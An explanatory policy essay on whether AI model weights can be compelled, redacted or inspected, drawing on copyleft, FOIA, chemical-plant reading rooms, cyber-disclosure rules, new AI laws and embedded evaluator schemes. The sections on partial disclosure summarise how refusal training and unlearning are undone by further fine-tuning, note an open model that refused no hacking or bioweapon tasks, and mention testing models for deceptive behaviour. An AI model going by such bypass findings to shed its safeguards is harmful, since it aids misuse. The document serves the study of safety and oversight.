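Some programmers argue that these terms could apply to a model trained on GPL code. They reason that training copies the code and the finished model can sometimes reproduce passages of it, so the weights contain the code or are at least based on it. In their view, a company that distributes the model must license the whole of it under the GPL and supply the form that people would use to modify it, which would mean the weights and perhaps the training code and data.

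The first step is the most disputed. The Munich court in the song lyrics case held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics, while a High Court judge in London held that the weights of an image model were not an infringing copy of the photographs used in training. Both rulings came from trial courts, and neither concerned a copyleft licence. American developers also rely on fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. If training is fair use, the developer does not need permission under the GPL and so need not accept its conditions.

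Even if weights do contain copies, the ordinary GPL applies only when someone distributes a program, and a closed-weight developer lets customers use its model without giving them a copy. Open-weight developers do distribute their models, but they have already released the weights. A related licence, the Affero GPL, requires people who modify a program and offer it over a network to give users the source, so it would be more useful to a plaintiff seeking closed weights.

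The main American case about open-source code and AI does not settle the matter. Programmers sued OpenAI, Microsoft and Microsoft's code-sharing site, GitHub, alleging that the companies' coding tools, Copilot and Codex, reproduced their code without the authors' names and licence terms. On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected their claim under a copyright statute that forbids removing such information. Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, wrote for the court that the tools create new works that never contained the information, rather than stripping it from an existing copy. The court declined to consider a separate theory about the training inputs because the programmers had forfeited it.

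Open-source supporters disagreed about the ruling. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*, reported alarm among programmers. Mullin (2026), writing for EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*. Two contract claims remain in the programmers' complaint and were not part of the appeal. One alleges a breach of the open-source licences and, according to Knowing Machines, survived an early attempt at dismissal in 2023. A ruling on that claim would be more relevant to copyleft, although the case is mainly about giving authors credit.

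No court appears to have ordered a developer to release weights under a copyleft licence. A programmer who won such a case would more likely get damages or an order to stop distributing the model. The GPL has no exception for dangerous software, but it requires anyone who cannot meet both its conditions and their other legal obligations to stop distributing the program. A developer that feared a hazard could therefore withdraw the model, though copies already downloaded would remain.

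### Weights in government contracts

A government agency can ask for weights when it buys a model, but its right to insist on them depends largely on who paid for the development. If an agency hires a company to train a model, the standard federal clauses generally give the government broad rights in data first produced under the contract. An optional clause lets the agency order such data for up to three years after it accepts the last item due. The term "data" includes software, so it may well cover weights, though the clauses were not written with weights in mind.

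An agency that buys an ordinary commercial product gets much less. It normally accepts the vendor's usual licence, and purchasing rules generally do not require vendors to supply technical information they do not customarily give the public. A closed-weight developer can therefore sell the government access to a model without handing over the weights.

The White House's more recent guidance also discourages agencies from asking for model weights. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued on 11 December, explains how agencies should check that the language models they buy are truthful and politically neutral. Where practicable, agencies should avoid making a vendor disclose "sensitive technical data, such as specific model weights". They must instead request the vendor's acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model or its data,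 guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. For some uses, they may also ask about training, safety filters and bias test results.

The memorandum does not explain whether weights are sensitive because they are valuable or because they are dangerous. An agency with a good reason to inspect weights can still request them if it decides that avoiding the request is impracticable. The memorandum does not bind agencies buying for national security systems, and it expires after two years unless the White House extends it. It is compatible with the duty in M-25-21 to share custom-developed weights, because an agency can share weights it paid a contractor to make without demanding the weights of a commercial product.

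The restriction matters little when an agency is checking for political bias, because the agency can learn a good deal by sending the model questions. But the vendor supplies the minimum documents, and Lawfare criticised the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. An agency worried about a fault that appears only in rare circumstances would have more reason to examine the weights. It could do so on the vendor's premises to avoid creating another copy that someone could steal.

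### When a promise of secrecy gives way

Many contracts about weights require secrecy rather than openness. A cloud company that hosts a closed model has normally agreed to keep the weights confidential, as have the developer's employees.

A promise of secrecy usually cannot override a statute or court order that requires disclosure, because two parties cannot agree to cancel a duty they owe to someone else. Most confidentiality agreements say this and require the holder to warn the owner before disclosing. If a court orders a cloud company to produce a developer's weights, the company cannot refuse merely because it promised secrecy. But the warning gives the developer time to ask the judge to narrow the order or to let an expert inspect the model in place. Similarly, an agency cannot avoid FOIA by promising a vendor confidentiality, although the promise may help the agency claim Exemption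 4.

A legal duty to disclose overrides a promise of confidentiality only as far as the law requires. A statute that makes a developer report an accident to a regulator does not free the developer's staff to send the report to a newspaper, and would seldom require anyone to attach the weights. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. An employee would have a strong claim to that protection if she gave a regulator test results showing that her employer had lied about its safeguards, but not if she posted the weights online to prove the same point.

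That federal protection may not help an employee who discovers a serious danger but no breach of the law. California's 2025 act partly fills this gap. It bars developers of the largest models from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from telling the state attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk.

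## Disclosure laws with a safety exception built in

Some disclosure laws include rules for dangerous information, so the holder does not have to rely on an exemption written for another purpose, as the Navy tried to do with its explosives maps. American law on chemical plants restricts how people can view the information. The rule on cyberattacks against listed companies lets the government postpone disclosure, and an EU law on software flaws limits who receives the reports. Legislators have used some of these approaches in AI laws.

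### Worst-case plans for chemical plants

The Clean Air Act requires plants that hold large amounts of very dangerous chemicals to file a risk management plan with the EPA. The plan includes estimates of how far a chemical would spread in a worst-case accident and how many people live within that distance, and it lists the kinds of buildings there. Congress wanted the public to see these plans. The Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000) explains that the EPA did not expect regulation alone to make plants safe and relied on informed neighbours to press companies to do more.

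The EPA intended to put the more than 15,000 plans online, but the FBI objected that anyone in the world could search them anonymously for a target. The EPA then posted the plans without the worst-case sections, but anyone could still request those sections in electronic form under FOIA and post them.

Congress dealt with this in the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), which barred the release of the worst-case sections under FOIA for a year, and indefinitely if the government issued rules on access within that year. Before issuing the rules, officials had to assess how much posting the material online would increase the risk of crime and terrorism, and how much disclosure would encourage plants to prevent accidents. The rules then had to minimise both that risk and the risk of accidents. FOIA's Exemption 7(F), which kept the dam maps secret,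 requires no such comparison.

The act mainly restricts officials. An official who wilfully releases the worst-case sections faces a fine but not prison. A company may publish its own analysis, and about 1,000 plants had done so by August 2000. Qualified researchers, including those from public interest groups, can receive the data if they do not pass it on.

The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) called the risk of a terrorist attempt to cause a chemical release "real and credible". It warned that an online database would offer "one-stop shopping", because attackers could compare all the plants and choose the best target. It also considered anonymous access dangerous, and anonymity was hard to prevent on the internet.

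The assessment of the benefits relied on an older public list of pollution from industrial plants. Plants that the press had named among the worst polluters appeared to have cut their emissions much more than others. Critics replied that economic factors and other regulations explained most of the cuts. The EPA accepted that publicity was only one cause, but still expected publicity about possible accidents to have a similar effect.

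Officials did not quantify the risk or the benefit in either assessment because they had no good way to estimate the likelihood of an attack. They chose caution because a deliberate release could do far more harm than most accidents, and because the danger from posting the data would begin immediately, while safety improvements would take time. The first reason has the same weakness as Judge Warren's reasoning about the hydrogen bomb article, since it accounts for the size of the harm but not its probability. But a mistake by these officials would do less harm, because they only made the material harder to get, whereas Warren stopped publication altogether.

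### The reading rooms

The rules took effect in August 2000. EPA and Department of Justice's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000) sets them out for the public:

- Anyone with government photo identification can read the analyses on paper in a federal reading room. The government had to open at least 50 of these rooms.
- Readers can take handwritten notes but cannot photocopy the pages or take them away.
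- Each reader can see the analyses for up to 10 plants a month, anywhere in the country. Plants that could affect the area where the reader lives or works do not count towards the limit.
- People can ask an online service whether an address might be within reach of a worst-case accident. The service does not name the plant.
- Local emergency committees and fire departments may also let people read the analyses for nearby plants.

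The monthly limit is well designed. It lets a resident compare the local plant with a few similar ones elsewhere, but at that rate one person would have needed 125 years to read all 15,000 analyses.

Environmental groups, journalists and members of the public objected when the government proposed the rules. One critic pointed out that accidents had killed people and forced evacuations, while the risk assessment did not cite a single successful terrorist attack on an American plant. The agencies answered that the police had recently stopped two plots. Another critic argued that terrorists could just as well use baseball schedules and stadium capacities. The agencies replied that an attacker can turn a chemical plant into a weapon, but not a stadium.

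Others complained that the rules would undo the benefits of disclosure, because the government's own assessment had found that people use information when it is easy to get. Some also expected local officials to stop discussing the hazards for fear of prosecution. The agencies said officials could still tell residents the figures, as long as they did not hand out the restricted pages or the database.

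The agencies promised "reasonable access", but hardly anyone uses the reading rooms. EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information*, a 2025 paperwork filing, reports 55 rooms and 36 visits from 2022 to 2024. For an earlier filing, EPA contacted state and local agencies, and none had recorded a visit. By comparison, 177 million Americans live where a worst-case accident could reach them, according to a 2025 letter from the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters citing an EPA analysis.

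The EPA attributes the low number of visits, a dozen a year, partly to a website that people can use instead. Probably few people know the rooms exist, and fewer still will travel to one to copy figures by hand. Whatever the reason, so few visits cannot create much of the public pressure that the EPA was counting on.

The current dispute is about the less sensitive parts of the plans, which Congress never restricted. In 2017 the EPA required plants to give safety information to anyone who asked. It dropped the requirement in 2019 on security grounds and restored it in 2024 for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant. In March 2024 it opened an online tool with plants' names, chemicals and accident histories, but without the worst-case analyses. In January 2025 industry groups asked the new administration to shut the tool down, and the EPA had removed it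 by April. A coalition that includes unions and environmental groups objected that removing such basic facts "would do nothing to improve security".

In February 2026, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed bringing the tool back without its map and allowing searches only by county or plant name. Plants would no longer have to answer requests, and the reading rooms would remain for the worst-case analyses. Removing the map is a weak precaution, since anyone who knows a plant's name can find the plant on another map. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane (2026) expected a final rule later that year.

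A reading room works for a paper document because a reader taking notes by hand cannot copy much. The nearest equivalent for model weights is supervised testing with a limit on outputs, as in the inspection rooms used in lawsuits.

### Postponing news of a cyberattack

Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, has required listed companies to report serious cyberattacks publicly. A company must report an attack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company can leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder its response or repairs.

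The Attorney General can postpone the report by telling the SEC in writing that immediate disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final delay of up to 60 days, but only for national security. Any further delay requires an order from the SEC.

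A company sends its request to the FBI, which examines the threat and may refer the case to the Justice Department for a decision, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. Skadden (2023), another law firm, notes that the request alone does not extend the deadline, so a company still waiting for an answer on the fourth day has to file its report. If the Attorney General ends a delay early, the company again has four business days to file, according to Mondaq.

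The best-known delay concerned AT&T, which learned on 19 April 2024 that a hacker claimed to have copied its call logs, according to its report to the SEC (AT&T (2024)). The Justice Department approved delays on 9 May and 5 June, and the company disclosed the theft on 12 July. The records covered the calls and texts of nearly all its customers. The department told Scripps News that the incident "met the standard" for a delay, but its reasons remained unclear. Call records can reveal who has been talking to a police informant, so officials may have needed time to protect people. Customers, meanwhile, waited 12 weeks to learn that someone had their records. In August, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to the Attorney General with questions about the breach (Grassley (2024)).

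The delay granted in 2025 to F5, which makes equipment for managing network traffic, is easier to justify. F5 discovered in August that hackers had taken some of its source code and information about flaws it had not yet fixed. The Justice Department approved a delay in September, and F5 announced the theft on 15 October, when it also released software updates. Customers could therefore install the updates as soon as they learned of the theft. An earlier announcement might have mostly helped other attackers. The department does not appear to publish a list of requests, so outsiders cannot tell how many it has refused.

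If a thief stole the weights of a listed AI developer's best model, the developer would probably have to report the theft and could ask for a delay. The report would not have to include anything that helped someone use the weights.

### Reports of software flaws in the EU

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report to the authorities any actively exploited vulnerability in a product and any severe incident affecting its security. The law firm Freshfields describes an actively exploited vulnerability as a flaw that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used to get into a system without the owner's permission. The duty began on 11 September 2026 and covers hardware and software sold in the EU, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Organisations that support open-source software must also report,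 to the extent that they help develop the product.

A manufacturer that learns of an exploited flaw must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, according to itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available or, for a severe incident, a month after the fuller notice. The manufacturer sends each report to ENISA and a national response team at the same time, through a single online platform.

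The national team normally passes the report to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is on sale. It can delay this on justified cybersecurity grounds for as long as strictly necessary, for example while the manufacturer and the researcher who found the flaw are still coordinating a fix. The team must tell ENISA why it is delaying and when it expects to share the report.

In particularly exceptional cases, even ENISA receives only an outline at first. The manufacturer must indicate that attackers have used the flaw in only one member state, that sharing the details would harm that state's essential interests, or that sharing them would create an imminent and high risk. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) describes a further law that governs how authorities use the power to delay.

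The same guide calls the resulting register of unfixed flaws "an extraordinary target". More than 50 security specialists raised this objection in a 2023 open letter, while legislators were still debating the act. They also feared that governments would use the flaws for spying. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) reports that critics of GOLD EAGLE, the White House's clearinghouse for software flaws, also worry about keeping so many reports in one place.

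The danger is realistic. In January 2024, hackers used a flaw in remote-access software to break into an American government system that held security plans for chemical plants. The government found no evidence that they had taken any data, but could not rule out that they had seen it.

The best protection against such a theft is to keep the most dangerous details out of the register. The act partly does this, because the 72-hour notice need only describe the general nature of the flaw and how attackers are using it, and the more detailed report comes after a fix exists. At least one attacker already knows about each flaw, so the register adds less danger than a list of flaws that no attacker had found. But a skilled thief could still learn from a general notice which product to examine, and many customers take months to install a fix.

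A company that sells AI software in the EU may have to report an exploited flaw in it. The report describes the flaw and would not normally need to include the model's weights.

### What the new AI laws require

California's 2025 transparency act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all require developers to publish some safety information and to send more to officials in private. A voluntary EU code of practice gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU act.

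| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Strictest duties apply to | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same group | Models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
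| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The 2026 amendments made it much more like California's act, including in its requirement to publish a safety framework.

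In California, a developer has to explain in its framework how it assesses catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The developer also publishes a report with each new model and privately sends the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. These summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records act. From 2027, the office will publish an annual summary of the incidents with identifying details removed.

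California's redaction rule gives AI developers a good deal of freedom. They have to justify each redaction, such as a withheld test result, but no official has to approve it. A listed company, by contrast, needs the Attorney General's agreement to delay disclosing a cyberattack.

Letting developers redact without prior approval makes sense for small cuts, since officials would struggle to approve every one in time. It works less well when a developer redacts an embarrassing result and calls it dangerous, because the developer may hold the only complete copy. The state attorney general can sue over a violation but would first need grounds to suspect one. Legislators could improve the rule by letting a state official inspect the unredacted version on request.

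California's definition of a critical safety incident includes the theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. Under that part of the definition, a developer would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied the weights and quietly used them. The EU's code is stricter, because developers who sign it agree to report serious security breaches, including any theft of weights, within five days.

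The EU act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under the code, these developers send the AI Office a detailed safety report on each model. They publish a summary of the report if the public needs it to assess or reduce the risks, and can leave out of it anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office therefore sees much of the information withheld from the public, which is the main advantage over California's system.

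### Whether any of these laws reaches the weights

None of the three laws requires a developer to publish its weights or to routinely give the government a copy.

The EU AI Act rewards publication by exempting developers from preparing some documents if they release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and information about its design. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the act does not encourage anyone to publish the most dangerous weights.

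The European Commission's investigative powers come closest to a duty to hand over weights. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, and to evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complies. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can ask for access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine.

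The act does not include weights in that list. The Commission could argue that inspecting them is an appropriate technical means when API queries would miss a hidden fault. The developer could reply that the Commission may ask only for what is strictly necessary, and that testing on the developer's own computers would be enough. This argument seems stronger against a demand for a copy of the weights than against a demand to inspect them in place. If the Commission did obtain a copy, the act would require it to protect trade secrets, secure the data and delete it when no longer needed.

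### American bills that would go further

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have the Energy Department test advanced models. Developers would have to provide the materials needed for testing on request, explicitly including a model's code, training data and weights. A developer that did not comply could not deploy the model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

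A later bill from Senator Mark Warner, the Secure AI Development Act, would replace the White House's voluntary testing framework with a mandatory review by the National Security Agency, according to Faegre Drinker. The agency could do the review with its own copy of the weights or on the developer's premises, where some outside evaluators already have access.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would instead require companies that operate AI models to be able to shut them down, and to report to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of doing so. Ignoring an emergency order from the department could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The bill could still affect the publication of weights, because a developer cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded. Depending on how Congress defined the duty, a developer might decide that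 the safest way to comply was to keep its weights closed.

None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends in January.

Under a law like Hawley and Blumenthal's, officials would hold several companies' most valuable and possibly most dangerous models. These would be a much more attractive target than the EU's register of flaws, because a thief could use the weights directly. The copies would probably be agency records under FOIA, protected mainly by Exemption 4, which covers commercial secrets rather than hazards. In 1999 Congress passed an act that barred the release of the chemical plants' worst-case analyses and set rules for how officials could share them. A law that collected weights could include similar restrictions and rules.

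## Whether model weights can be disclosed in part

Many legal compromises over dangerous records depend on removing the dangerous part and releasing the rest. FOIA's segregability rule requires agencies to do this, and the Department of Energy offered to rewrite the secret passages of the hydrogen bomb article. A weights file is not divided into passages that could be removed or rewritten. A large model uses billions of numbers for each fragment of text, and many of the numbers that help it explain a dangerous virus also help it explain a cold. Researchers cannot yet reliably find and delete only the dangerous numbers.

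A developer can try to make a safer model by leaving hazardous material out of the training data, removing hazardous knowledge after training, or teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests. Each method produces a different file from the one requested. An agency that received a FOIA request could argue that it need not do any of this, because FOIA does not require agencies to create new records. If a court agreed, the agency would have to release the whole model or none of it.

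### Leaving hazardous material out of training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the first method in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion fragments of text. They trained one on all of this text, and for the others they first removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

The filter used a list of key terms drawn from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strict version removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8 percent of the main training set. A looser version, which the team used only in the last stage of training, sent the flagged documents to a small AI classifier, which returned about half of them to the training data. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

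The team then tested the models' knowledge related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer would have earned 46 percent on the original multiple-choice test, so the team removed questions that a model could guess. In a harder format, where the models could not compare the answers, the filtered models scored about the same as chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

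The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing subject during up to 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million fragments of text about it. Models protected by methods applied after training resisted less than a tenth as much. This is good evidence that something like redaction is possible. But the further training took only about 17 hours on two chips, and a government could do far more. The models were also weak by current standards, because the team stopped the original training once the unfiltered one could answer half the questions on the public test.

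A filtered model can still use information supplied to it. When the team supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well, so someone who finds the missing papers can give them to the model. O'Brien and colleagues reply that such a person could read the papers without the model's help. That is convincing when the person needs a single fact, but less so when a highly capable model could combine a hundred papers into a plan.

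The same weakness could be useful for managed access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could keep the hazardous documents in a separate library and give the model access to it only for trusted users. This resembles the classified annexes that Justice Blackmun recommended in the Hawaii case. An open-weight developer could publish a filtered model and withhold the library, though this would help only if the documents were hard to find elsewhere.

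Filtering has to happen before training, so it cannot help an official who receives a request for a finished model. It also probably works better for biology than for hacking, because papers on dangerous viruses contain recognisable terms, whereas a model can learn to attack software from the same ordinary code it learns to fix. Outsiders may also find filtering hard to check. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they tested the result.

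### Removing knowledge afterwards

Removing knowledge from a finished model is called unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with a leading unlearning method, circuit breaking, which trains the model so that its internal activity stays unchanged on harmless text but is scrambled on hazardous text. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions. It also impaired the models' answers even when the relevant passage was provided, which filtering failed to do.

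However, the effect wore off quickly, even when the team trained the models further on harmless Wikipedia articles. Earlier studies found that such protection rarely survived more than a few hundred steps of further training. This is a serious problem for treating unlearning as redaction, because a hospital that adapted a published model to its own paperwork, for example, might restore the missing knowledge by accident.

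The team quotes one explanation from a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, who found that further training rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top. If so, unlearning mostly hides information in the weights rather than removing it.

Filtering and circuit breaking worked best together, but no model, even with both protections, withstood further training combined with supplied passages. Teaching the models false biology worked no better than filtering alone and often raised their scores on the hazardous questions.

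### Training a model to refuse

A model that refuses a dangerous request still has the knowledge to answer it, so fine-tuning can bring the answers back. Some open-weight models rarely refuse such requests. When the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

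Before releasing its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI planned for the possibility that people would make them stop refusing harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained private copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a skilled attacker might achieve. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It might have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open-weight models.

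According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger model did not reach the High level. On most of the biology tests, OpenAI also found another open-weight model that scored about as well or better. These results contributed to the decision to publish.

OpenAI estimated how dangerous the whole file would be without the model's refusals, then decided whether to release it. It removed nothing from the file. The estimate is a much better basis for that decision than whether the published version refuses, and the comparison with other open models addresses marginal risk directly. But OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and judged the results itself. The results also reflect 2025 methods, and the weights will stay in circulation as methods improve.

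Filtering is the only one of the three methods that currently looks durable enough to be worth requiring if a judge or funder wants a developer to publish a safer version of a dangerous model. For a leading model, filtering could mean paying for the training again.

### Examining a model without taking a copy

An outsider often needs only the answer to a question about the weights, and can get it in several ways without receiving the file.

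The simplest form of partial access is remote querying, in which an outside tester sends requests to the model and studies the answers. This can prove that a model will help with a particular task, but not that it never will. The tester must also trust the developer to connect her to the right model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a nearly finished model misses dangers that arise earlier, while the developer is using it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which querying the model can't reveal.

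Supervised inspection goes further because the outsider works on the developer's machines and can study the weights, the model's internal activity, earlier versions and perhaps the training data, much as experts read source code under a protective order. This gives her a better chance of finding a hidden fault or its cause. But she depends on the developer's files and tools, as the newspapers suing OpenAI did, and other scientists cannot repeat her work.

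A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, can show which file someone examined. The standard algorithm SHA-256 reduces a file of any size to a string of 64 characters. If one weight changes, the string changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string. The developer publishes the string, which does not reveal the weights. Anyone who later has access to a file can run SHA-256 on it to check whether it is the same one.

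Nobody can tell from the fingerprint how the model behaves. A compressed copy of the model has a different fingerprint, even if its answers are almost identical. A customer who uses a closed model remotely cannot calculate the fingerprint, so somebody with access to the servers has to confirm that the company is running the file that was examined.

The last option is third-party custody, in which an independent organisation keeps a sealed copy of the weights and opens it only under agreed conditions, such as a court order. Developers replace their models often, so in the hypothetical hospital lawsuit, the version that the attackers used might be gone by the time the case reached a judge. A custodian could still have it, and the fingerprint would prove that nobody had altered it. But the sealed copy would also need protection from thieves.

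These arrangements suit a judge, regulator or investigator with a specific question, but none of them replaces open weights for people who want to build on a model or study it without permission.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two companies began large experiments with supervised inspection in late 2026. In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic did not simply publish the information because some of it could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic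 cannot veto their conclusions.

In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The fullest accounts of the terms are Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and, for Apollo, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Six METR staff | Six Apollo staff, for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks |
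| What they can examine | Much of what an employee can | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, with selected tests and transcripts |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on models used only internally |
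| What the evaluators can reveal about the limits | Whether the company made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affect the conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and how that affected the conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask to delay publication, under what its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls "responsible disclosure periods". A short delay makes sense if the company is repairing a flaw in its safeguards, but it needs a fixed limit for the same reason that security researchers set one.

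A company can remove much of the evidence from a report even without a veto over its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason may have been safety, commercial interest or both, and readers cannot tell which applied to a particular redaction.

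*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written earlier for METR, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report, so there was probably less that it wanted to hide. I expect this pattern to continue, and evaluators who see more will probably be able to publish a smaller share of it.

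METR's right to disclose that it had lost evidence is therefore valuable, because it lets readers know how far they are taking the conclusions on trust. Apollo has a similar right. It cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell its team unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Outside review is the weakest part of both arrangements. If Transluce objects to a redaction, it can complain to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's full findings. This is a safeguard, but the committee belongs to the organisation under examination, whereas a judge settles such disputes under a protective order. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards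 yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

The companies also choose who gets access, and they can end a voluntary scheme more easily than they could get out of a legal duty. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give evaluators employee-level access, and Mowshowitz argues that the company's terms fall short of that. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz still welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to make them.

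### How long withholding helps

Keeping a model's weights closed protects the public only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates this delay using a general index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

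When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the gap was only 64 days. It then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. The 64-day figure is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to withhold a model, since it measures how long that level of ability stayed out of public hands. Other major open models were 71 to 175 days behind at release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

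The delay seems to be longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry made that estimate for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, had put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so these figures do not show that the gap widened again.

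How GLM-5.3 compares with Anthropic's Mythos 5 depends on the task. In results that Z.ai published, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding software flaws, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent. On a test of building working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

One could conclude from these numbers that withholding weights achieves little. Scientists and small companies lose the use of a model, and a few months later attackers can download something similar from a developer in another country. Closed models may even help open ones catch up, because a rival can train its model on a closed model's answers, which is called distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company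 Graphistry suggested Z.ai might have done this with GLM-5.2, and that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If the researchers are right, rivals can reproduce much of what a model can do even when its weights are secret.

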